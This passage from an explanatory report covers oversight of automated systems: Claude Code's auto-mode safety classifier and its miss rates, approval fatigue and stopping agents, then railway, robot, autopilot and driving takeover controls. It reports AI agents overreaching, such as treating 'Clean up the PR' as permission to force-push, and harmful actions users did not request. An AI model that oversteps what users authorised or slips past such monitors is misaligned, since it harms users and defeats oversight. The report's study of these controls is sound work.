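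2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead, since the user can review them later with version-control software.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of safe ones. The second stage cut that to 0.4% but let more overreaching actions through. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

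When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is connected, it ends the process. For a few kinds of action, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, the classifier is supposed to refuse even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

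The user thus no longer approves actions beforehand, and work continues unless the classifier blocks it or the user interrupts. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a similar choice. Anthropic's August article compares the July 2026 version of Codex's Auto-review mode with Claude Code's auto mode, and Codex's Full Access mode with the Claude Code mode that skips prompts. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the article appeared.

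### A test with 1,053 people

To justify the new default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, where they worked with Claude Code and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. The classifier judged the same commands.

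The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to fill in every combination:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The bottom row shows 116 dangerous commands that got past the classifier. If every command had also needed the tester's approval, 110 would still have got through, so prompting people about everything would have caught six more in over a thousand sessions.

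Testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but differences between testers may also contribute, because those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. Testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue cannot account for most of the misses.

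Participants were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they were using an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. A programmer with a customer database on the same machine might read the prompts more closely. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that the classifier would probably still do better than ordinary users, but the study does not show how it compares with someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic concedes in its engineering account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

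A second comparison used real work instead of an artificial setting. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. The model found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

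The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files, which are separate from the result with the testers.

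### What the classifier misses

The commands in the tester study were clearly dangerous. Real overreach is often harder to recognise, because the agent goes further than the user wanted while trying to help. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 such actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

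In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. People make the same mistake when they are delegated work and treat a general instruction as approval for every step, because a short request cannot list everything it rules out.

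Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Who checks | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, at its rate in the tester study | 8.9 | 1.1 | 40 |
| Classifier, at its rate on the 52 real cases | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| People, at their average rate | 1.4 | 8.6 | Not measured |
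| People, after 50 or more prompts | 0.5 | 9.5 | Not measured |

The rates in the table come from different datasets. The 89%, 13.6% and 5% come from the tester study, the 17% comes from the 52 employee cases, and the 40 false blocks are based on the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' 10,000 actions. Anthropic changed the classifier between the tests, and the figure of 10 dangerous actions is invented, so the table is only a rough guide to proportions.

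More than four out of five blocks in this example stop something harmless. That would be intolerable if each one woke a person up, but here the agent usually only has to try once more. A person who spends five seconds on each prompt needs almost 14 hours to answer 10,000 of them, and most of the dangerous actions still run.

The example also helps explain the limits of three blocks in a row and twenty in a session. At the ordinary rate of about 49 blocks per 10,000 actions, a session would need some 4,000 actions to reach twenty. Three in a row would almost never happen by chance if blocks were independent. An agent that reaches that limit is probably stuck on something it has no permission to do, so it is a good time to ask the user.

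### Why people question plans more often

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission prompts, so people who approve nearly every prompt are evidently willing to say no to a plan.

A plan is a better place to ask for human judgement than a permission prompt. It comes before the work begins, when the user has to stop anyway, and it describes the aim in ordinary language. A permission prompt interrupts the work and may consist of a line of code whose effect depends on files the user has not opened. There are also many more prompts than plans. But the 39% does not show that people catch dangerous steps in plans, because users also reject plans when they prefer another method or have changed their minds. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

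Approving a plan leaves its details open. "Remove outdated test data" may be a sensible step, but the agent may then delete the wrong folder. Approving plans and checking actions catch different mistakes, so a user who has approved a plan still needs something to check the commands that carry it out.

An organisation that relies on human approval can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Hsu and colleagues propose that banks occasionally slip a wrong but harmless proposal into the queue, intercept it before it runs and count how many reviewers notice. The banks would also record how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. The planted errors are the most informative measure, because a low rejection rate can just mean that the agent makes few mistakes. These errors have to be rare enough that reviewers do not learn to hunt for them, and varied enough to resemble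 the agent's real mistakes.

### From approving to interrupting

Even before auto mode became the default, users were moving on their own from approving actions beforehand to intervening by exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions.

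Experienced users also interrupted more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's request and the agent's next stop. Users who let the agent run have to interrupt it when it goes wrong, whereas those who approve each step have little need to, because they can refuse the next one.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but the reasons users interrupted only partly support it. The most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and the next (17%) was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither figure measures how often users caught a harmful action in time. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

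The agent can take on some of the burden by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions have an advantage over permission prompts because they come when the agent is actually unsure, but they give no protection when it is confident and wrong.

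Users also have to interrupt in time. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes at the start of 2026. A user who checks every ten minutes may not discover a deleted folder until nearly ten minutes after the deletion. Little is lost if the folder has a backup, but an email to a customer is harder to undo, so the user has to veto it before it is sent.

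Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers and other developers had built on its models, Anthropic's own model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones, few enough that a person might usefully read and approve each one. A designer could require approval for those and let the rest proceed unless someone vetoes them, provided that the software can identify the irreversible ones. Willison prefers to rely less on catching bad actions, and is looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm.

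## Switches and control forces for taking over

An operator who decides to take over needs a control to press, push or release. The best design depends on what the operator's body is likely to do at that moment and on whether the machine can safely stop.

### Dead man's handles and vigilance devices

A train driver who has collapsed cannot press a stop button. Railways that put a single person in the cab therefore adopted the dead man's handle, which the driver has to hold down while the train is moving. If the driver lets go, a spring pushes the handle up and the brakes come on. Some trains have a pedal that works the same way.

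A dead man's pedal detects only a loss of pressure, so it fails if an unconscious driver keeps pressing. In January 2003 the driver of a commuter train had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney. The official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had held the pedal in the running position. The train overturned on a curve at almost twice the speed limit, and seven people died, including the driver. Holding a pedal for hours is also tiring, and some drivers wedge it down.

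A vigilance device requires the driver to show repeated signs of attention instead of applying steady pressure. A timer restarts whenever the driver moves a control or presses a button. If it runs out, a lamp lights, then a buzzer sounds, and then the brakes come on. If the timer runs for 60 seconds and the warnings last another five, a train at 120 km/h (33 metres a second) could travel almost 2.2 kilometres after the driver collapses before it starts to brake.

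A shorter interval would reduce that distance but produce more prompts, and drivers can learn to answer frequent prompts by reflex, even when half asleep. A driver who presses the button is conscious but may still have missed a red signal, so many railways also enforce signals and speed limits automatically.

### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is for someone who is awake and sees the danger. The robot manufacturer ABB defines it as a state that overrides all the robot's other controls, cuts power to the arm's motors and stops every moving part. It also cuts power to any other dangerous function the robot controls, such as a welding torch.

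The usual emergency stop is a large red button that latches, staying down until someone twists or pulls it out. Releasing it must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command. If a worker hit the button because a robot had caught a colleague's sleeve, and the button sprang back and restarted the robot, the arm would move again while they were still freeing the sleeve. The separate start command also prevents a third person from setting the robot moving by releasing the button without knowing why it was pressed.

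*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements for robots that work with people, drawn from 14 standards, reports and papers. It treats the override as part of the system's basic design, but places authorising a restart after a failure under the day-to-day division of control.

An emergency stop can cut the power immediately or first use it to brake. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, calls these stop categories 0 and 1. The distance a machine needs to stop is

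stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a heavy carriage is moving at 2 metres per second. If it coasts without power and friction slows it by 0.5 metres per second every second, it travels 4 metres. If its motor brakes it at 4 metres per second every second, it travels half a metre, after which the power can go off. This controlled stop is much shorter, but it relies on the motor and its electronics, which may have failed. A machine with strong mechanical brakes can stop quickly without the motor or its electronics.

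### Why clenching must stop a robot

Fences normally keep workers away from a factory robot, but someone teaching it a new movement may have to stand inside the fence while it has power. The US workplace safety agency OSHA describes the usual protection. The robot runs in manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the worker holds an enabling switch, often built into the portable control unit. The switch has three positions:

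| Position | Worker's grip | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Released | Stops |
| 2 | Held halfway | Can move |
| 3 | Squeezed hard | Stops |

The third position is there because people in an emergency may either let go of an object or hold it more tightly, according to tests cited in a note in the US robot safety standard, reproduced in *Operation of enabling switches*. JHFOSTER's *Euchner ZSM*, a distributor's product page, also lists a two-position "dead-man" version, which stops the machine only on release. A worker who squeezed that switch as the robot's arm swung towards them would keep the arm moving. A three-position switch stops the arm on either reflex, so the worker doesn't have to remember which one is correct.

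When a clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes back through its middle position. IEC 60204-1 therefore requires the robot to remain stopped as the switch returns from position 3 (fully squeezed) to position 2 (the middle), so the worker has to let go and start again. Under the standard for the switches (IEC, 2020), the middle position only permits movement and a separate control has to start it, so picking up the control unit cannot by itself set the arm in motion. The switch has two sets of contacts. If one set welds shut, the other can still stop the robot, and a safety relay that detects the mismatch prevents a restart.

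The speed limit gives the worker time to react before the arm moves far. If the worker takes half a second to react, an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels 12.5 centimetres before it begins to stop. At 2 metres per second it would travel a metre. The switch does not protect a worker who is looking the other way. Holding it halfway for a long time is also tiring, and under the US standard designers should consider this.

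### The autopilot's disconnect button

A robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a pilot must take over as soon as the autopilot is switched off. Section 25.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which also governs mode displays, requires a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on both control wheels and another for the automatic throttle on the thrust levers. The FAA's guidance on complying with the rule, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), adds that pilots should be able to find the autopilot control without looking and press it without shifting their grip or nudging the wheel. A backup way to disconnect is sometimes necessary too, but a circuit breaker is not an acceptable one.

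When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a light and a sound that differ from every other cockpit warning. This applies even when one of them pressed the disconnect button, since the other may not have noticed. The FAA recommends that the sound continue until a pilot silences it, for example by pressing that button.

The rule also limits the jolt at disengagement, called a transient. If the autopilot has been holding the nose against a steady force, the nose moves when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions the jolt may cause no more than slight discomfort or a little extra work. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may be severe enough to cause non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not require exceptional skill, alertness or strength. If a large jolt is likely, the FAA wants the crew alerted beforehand, a principle it calls "Bark before Bite".

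Pilots sometimes push the controls against the autopilot without first pressing the disconnect button, for instance to avoid another aircraft. Under the rule, the autopilot must not create a hazard when they do. The FAA accepts an autopilot that disengages under a significant force. It also accepts one that stays engaged, provided that a long push or a sudden release is safe. On some aircraft, 25 pounds has proved a suitable threshold for disengaging in phases of flight other than the approach. The threshold should be high enough that a pilot who gently bumps the control column while getting into the seat does not disconnect the autopilot.

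Disconnecting the autopilot may take more force than moving the elevator. When the pilot applies a force between the two, the pilot and the autopilot can both be moving the tail. The FAA therefore advises that automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to relieve steady forces, should not work against the pilot in a way that would cause a dangerous movement once the autopilot disengages.

### Control wheel steering

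Control wheel steering lets a pilot steer without switching the autopilot off. It was the basic autopilot mode on the Lockheed L-1011, a 1970s airliner. Light pressure on the wheel changed the aircraft's attitude, and the autopilot then held the new attitude, much as Attitude Hold did for an Apollo commander. The pilot could make a small turn without correcting for every gust.

Garmin's *Control Wheel Steering (CWS)* (2026) describes a different arrangement under the same name. The pilot holds the autopilot disconnect button for five seconds, which frees the control surfaces from the autopilot's pitch and roll motors. The pilot flies by hand while the flight director matches its guidance to the aircraft's attitude. A white "CW" replaces "AP" on the display until the manoeuvre ends. A bump on the wheel cannot start this mode, but five seconds is too long to wait in an emergency.

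### Steering, braking and accelerating in a car

A car with driver assistance has no single equivalent of the disconnect button. The driver can override it with any of the main controls, and each has a different effect. In General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers and controls the speed on mapped roads, the effects are:

| Driver's action | Steering assistance | Automatic speed control | Afterwards |
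|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the wheel | Gives way | Continues | Steering can resume when the driver lets go |
| Presses the brake | Switches off | Switches off | The driver has to switch it on again |
| Presses the accelerator | Continues | Gives way | The car returns to its set speed |

The differences make sense. A driver who brakes may have seen a hazard that the car has not detected, so it would be dangerous for the car to speed up again when the driver releases the pedal. A driver who accelerates to pass a lorry usually wants the old speed back. But adaptive cruise control generally does not brake for the car ahead while the driver is pressing the accelerator, so a driver who rests a foot on the pedal can unintentionally disable this braking.

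Turning the wheel has the least consistent effect of the three. In some cars it ends the steering assistance but leaves the speed control on. A driver who swerves round an obstacle may then think the whole system is off, and be surprised when the car accelerates towards its set speed.

### Setting the force threshold

If the threshold for an override is too low, people take over by accident. If it is too high, they push and fail to take over. United Nations rules for lane-keeping systems cap the steering force that a driver needs at 50 newtons, about 11 pounds, but designers still have to choose a value below the cap. The trade-off can be written as

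expected harm = a × A + f × F

where A is the number of accidental takeovers, F is the number of failed ones, and a and f are the average harm that each does. Raising the threshold reduces A and increases F.

Suppose a failed takeover does 10 units of harm. An accidental one does 1 unit if the machine lets go quietly, but only 0.2 if a clear warning tells the operator. With invented figures for 100,000 flights, two thresholds compare as follows:

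| Threshold | Accidental takeovers | Failed takeovers | Harm if release is quiet | Harm with a clear warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 pounds | 50 | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| 35 pounds | 5 | 4 | 45 | 41 |

The higher threshold is better if the release is quiet, and the lower one is better if there is a clear warning, so a designer has to choose the force and the warning together. The right force may also change during a flight. The FAA has accepted higher forces on some aircraft for approaches, landings and go-arounds (abandoned landings), where an accidental disconnection is especially unwelcome.

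### Eastern 401: a takeover nobody noticed

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami when the light for its nose wheel failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, engaged the autopilot, which was supposed to hold that altitude, and began working on the light.

According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, just as the captain was telling the flight engineer to go below and check the wheel. NTSB investigators thought the captain might have pushed on the control column while turning to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was in use, released altitude hold and left the aircraft in control wheel steering for pitch. The autopilot was still on, so no disconnect warning sounded. Its engagement lever stayed in place, and the only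 signs of the change were that a light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two panels.

The different release forces could also have misled the pilots. If the 15-pound autopilot had been in use, a push of 17 pounds would have changed the captain's panel but not the first officer's. The NTSB believed that the other autopilot was engaged, in which case both panels would have changed, and it did not consider the mismatch critical.

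A single chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped 250 feet, but nobody reacted. A flashing light normally went with the chime, but Eastern had disabled it for heights below 2,500 feet. A controller saw a reading of 900 feet, doubted it because the equipment often briefly showed false altitudes, and asked only how things were "comin' along". The aircraft hit the Everglades, killing 101 of the 176 people aboard. The nose wheel had been down and locked all along, but both bulbs in its light had burned out.

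The NTSB never established for certain why the descent began. An unnoticed release could have started it, but the crew had also reduced engine power by hand. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the instruments, and their preoccupation explains why the descent continued for so long. Company policy had barred pilots from using control wheel steering, so they had little experience of how small a push could change the aircraft's pitch.

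Eastern apparently had to restore the flashing light at low altitude. The crash also helped lead to crew resource management, which trains crews to divide tasks and speak up about problems. United Airlines introduced it in 1981, and US rules later required it. Another lesson the FAA draws is that designers should make an accidental change of autopilot mode impossible to miss.

### China Airlines 140: pushing without taking over

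On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was landing by hand at Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever at about 1,000 feet. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain told him to disengage the go-around mode. The first officer instead engaged the autopilot while pushing the nose down. The autopilot also went into go-around mode and commanded a climb.

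The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains why pushing the control column made things worse. The first officer's push moved the elevator to bring the nose down, but the autopilot responded by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, which has about three times the elevator's area, to bring the nose up. They opposed each other for about 30 seconds, and the elevator's effect hid the growing imbalance until the stabiliser reached its nose-up limit.

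In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) would have disconnected the autopilot, but in the landing and go-around modes no amount of force would. The operating manual described this override as a protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour and also warned that it could put the aircraft dangerously out of trim. The first officer tried the trim switch on the control column, but it did not work while the autopilot was engaged. The sound that normally accompanied stabiliser movement was off for the same reason, and the position indicators were outside the pilots' forward view in a dark cockpit.

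The autopilot was off by the time the aircraft passed about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. The stall protection then added engine power, which raised the nose further because the A300's engines hang below its wings. The captain took over, could not push the nose down and tried to go around with still more power. The aircraft climbed at up to 53 degrees, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard.

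Airbus crews had faced the same conflict in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 incident, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and stalled repeatedly before the crew recovered. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot at 15 kilograms of force on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. The change would probably have prevented the Nagoya crash, since the struggle began well above that height. But Airbus had classified it as "recommended", and China Airlines postponed it until the flight computers needed other work.

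France ordered changes in August 1994. In November the FAA gave US operators 10 days to add warnings to their flight manuals and 60 days to modify the computers so that a 15-kilogram push would disconnect the autopilot in the landing and go-around modes too. The Japanese investigators, whose advice the FAA has posted as *ABS Recommendations* (2022), wanted the crew to be able to take control safely with a firm push at any altitude and in any phase of flight. They also asked Airbus to consider a function to stop a long push from putting the aircraft out of trim.

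The crash was also the main reason for the FAA's 1996 study of cockpit automation, according to the Federal Register (2004). The study recommended reviewing the autopilots of all large airliners for dangerous behaviour. The current US rule on pushing against the autopilot followed in 2006.

A lower force threshold could have saved the China Airlines flight at Nagoya, but it would also have made accidental releases like the one suspected on Eastern 401 more likely. A clear alert might have helped both crews. The Eastern crew needed to know that their autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the China Airlines crew that theirs was still moving the stabiliser.

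### Stopping software and undoing its work

Disconnecting the autopilot at Nagoya stopped the stabiliser without returning it to its earlier position. A stop command in software has the same limitation. Suppose an AI agent is deleting the wrong files at 50 a second, and the user presses stop after eight seconds. This protects the remaining files but doesn't restore the 400 already deleted.

The logic of the factory stop button also applies to software agents. Killing a program instantly can leave a file half written, so it is often better to let the program finish or cancel its current step, as in a controlled stop. The stop command also has to reach any background programs or other agents that the agent started. If they do not respond, the user or an administrator can withdraw the agent's passwords and network access, which is roughly like cutting the power to a robot's motors. The stop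 should also latch, so that a scheduled task does not restart the agent before the user has found out what went wrong.

Users often want to correct a process without ending it. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an emergency stop from an intervention, which changes what an automated system does for a limited time and then lets it resume. For example, the driver of a self-parking car may pause it while children pass, steer briefly by hand to avoid a tree's roots, or tell it to keep further from the tree this time.

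Herrmann's proposal also covers decisions about individual cases. If software predicts that a factory pump will soon fail, the plant operator might reject the warning or raise the pressure threshold for that pump alone. The operator could also test the new threshold on past failures to see whether the software would still have predicted them. Herrmann wants the interface to show what the automation is doing, suggest interventions and make them easy to start, end and sometimes revise.

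Because an intervention ends by itself, the user cannot forget to switch the automation back on. Herrmann expects users to realise clearly when the automation has resumed, but that depends on the display. Eastern's crew missed a change in the opposite direction, from automatic altitude control to manual, even though the signs were in front of them.

A system can undo completed work only if it prepares before the work begins. A checkpoint is a saved copy of files or data that the user can return to. If the system saves one every ten minutes, the user can lose up to ten minutes of good work along with the bad. Saving one before each change reduces that loss but takes more storage. The checkpoints that Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025 could restore files that the agent had changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by shell commands. A user who went back to a checkpoint could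 recover the old code and still be missing a folder that a command had deleted.

Restoring a checkpoint cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. A mail program can hold each message for 30 seconds before sending it, which gives the user time to stop it. A shop can cancel an order or refund a customer, although the customer may already have bought the item elsewhere. If neither a delay nor a remedy is practical, the only remaining option is to veto the action before the system carries it out.

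## Calling the operator back to take control

When an automated system reaches the limit of its abilities, it issues a takeover request, which signals the operator to resume control. An operator who overrides the system has already decided to step in, but one who receives a takeover request may have been reading or dozing a second earlier.

### From the signal to a steady car

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the driver answers emails on a phone, and roadworks ahead have removed the lane markings. The takeover has seven steps, some of which overlap:

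1. The car detects that it will not be able to follow the lane.
2. It alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibration.
3. The driver looks up.
4. The driver works out what is wrong, where the other cars are and what to do.
5. The driver puts down the phone and returns hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
6. The driver steers or brakes.
7. The driver settles the car in its lane at a suitable speed.

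Takeover time usually means the time from the alert to the first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) uses roughly this definition, but measures from the hazard itself if there is no alert. Takeover time does not measure whether the driver did the right thing. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after two seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and brakes after three.

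The last step, regaining steady control, can take much longer than the others. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steer steadily again. A car at 130 km/h covers well over a kilometre in that time. Few systems can warn the driver that far ahead, so designers should expect poor manual driving for the first half-minute and, where possible, have the system hand over on an easy stretch of road.

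### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else (Level 3 on the SAE scale). It originally limited them to 60 km/h. The version in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) raised the limit to 130 km/h and sets out what must happen when the car needs its driver:

| Time since the request began | What the car does |
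|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and shuts off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |

A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping it with the hazard lights on. The car may start the manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure, such as a loss of power to the brakes.

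At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres a second, so it covers 361 metres during a ten-second warning, 144 of them before the warning has to escalate. If the driver never responds, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second every second. Stopping then takes nine seconds and

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres

At 130 km/h, the whole sequence takes 19 seconds and 524 metres, or less if the car slows down during the warning, which the rule allows. If the car knows about something in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it.

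A car cannot give its driver ten seconds' notice of a sudden hazard, such as a load falling off a lorry. It must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the hazard, and keep driving in the meantime. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself. The car therefore needs emergency braking as well as a ten-second warning, and one that needs its driver within two seconds does not meet the rule.

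The car must also check that the driver is present and available. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. A monitoring system checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two kinds within the past 30 seconds. If it has not, the car gives a separate warning, then issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

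These limits are loose. A driver who falls asleep just after passing the monitor's check could go 30 seconds before the car has to react. If 15 seconds of warning, 10 seconds of takeover request and 9 seconds of braking then follow, a car at 130 km/h could travel just over two kilometres with a sleeping driver. Manufacturers may use shorter intervals, and they have little reason to wait if a camera can detect closed eyes.

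The driver ends the automation by pressing a dedicated control or by steering firmly enough. Pressing a pedal also ends it if the driver is holding the wheel, but a firm press with no hands on the wheel only triggers a takeover request. Once a request has begun, the driver can end the automation by taking hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. The car must then hand over completely. It may gradually reduce its steering help, but it may not switch to a lesser mode that keeps steering, which could leave the driver unsure who was in control.

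A car that has stopped by itself stays stopped until the driver moves it, and the driver must restart the engine before using the system again. Any car that drives itself above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, because the hard shoulder is usually a much better place to stop than a fast lane.

Later amendments have not changed the timing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises the first four supplements to the 2023 version as covering matters such as lane changes and magnetic interference. A fifth, which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would exempt systems approved under a broader new UN regulation on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). A UN forum approved the broader rules that month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but they are not yet in force. Countries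 have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, under a notice from the United Nations (2026).

### The cars that used it

Hardly anyone can now buy a car of this kind. In 2025 only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda had production models, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*, and Honda had made only 100, for lease in Japan. In January 2026 Mercedes suspended its Drive Pilot, which Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* describes as the first such system offered in the United States. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW planned to drop its version from the 7 Series in late April. These had been the only two systems on offer in Germany, where Mercedes's worked at up to 95 km/h and BMW's at up to 60 km/h, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

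Both companies found the technology expensive for what it could do. According to S&P Global (2026), buyers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system that worked only in good weather on approved motorways and often switched itself off. BMW's head of research said demand was too low to make it profitable. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's note, adds that BMW had managed the handover problem without solving it. The two explanations are related, since narrow operating conditions make handovers easier to manage but also leave the driver little time to read while the car drives itself.

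Mercedes is introducing a system that steers hands-free at up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to be ready to take over at all times. It is due to launch in Germany at the end of 2026 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). Other manufacturers still plan to let drivers look away. Volkswagen has begun tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors will offer its system first in the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

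### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which yielded 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, well under ten seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range comes from differences in how much time the drivers had. In the slowest case, they had a 60-second countdown and took about 20 seconds to take over. Drivers with a minute to spare finish what they are doing first, so a long takeover time does not prove that they were unable to respond sooner. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

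Comparisons within the same study are more informative, because the other conditions stay the same:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and idle | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
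| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible alert, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and audible alerts each come from five or fewer studies, but the table still supports two features of the UN rule. A light alone is a poor way to alert a driver who is looking elsewhere. Watching a film on the dashboard is also safer than watching one on a phone, which the rule cannot govern, because the car can switch off the dashboard screen and the driver has nothing to put down.

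Practice makes a large difference, which makes the results harder to apply to everyday driving. Many participants knew they were in an experiment on takeovers and met several within an hour, while a car owner may go months without one. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where a crash cannot injure anyone, and only five took place in a real car.

Averages also hide the slow drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual takeovers could have taken much longer than the means, and that collisions come from the outliers. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long right tail typical of reaction times. A six-second warning would then be too short for about one request in 23, and a ten-second warning for about one in 370. Even with ten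 seconds' warning, a car model sold in large numbers would perform minimal risk manoeuvres every day.

Some research tries to predict how well people take over as well as how fast. Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, built a model from 753 simulated takeovers and checked it against another 729. It predicted crash probability accurately and braking moderately well. The time available, traffic density and previous practice mattered most, while the driver's age and non-driving activities explained little. Distraction may matter more in other scenarios, because Zhang and colleagues note that every experiment behind the model used the same one, two crashed cars blocking the lane, which even a distracted driver can understand at a glance.

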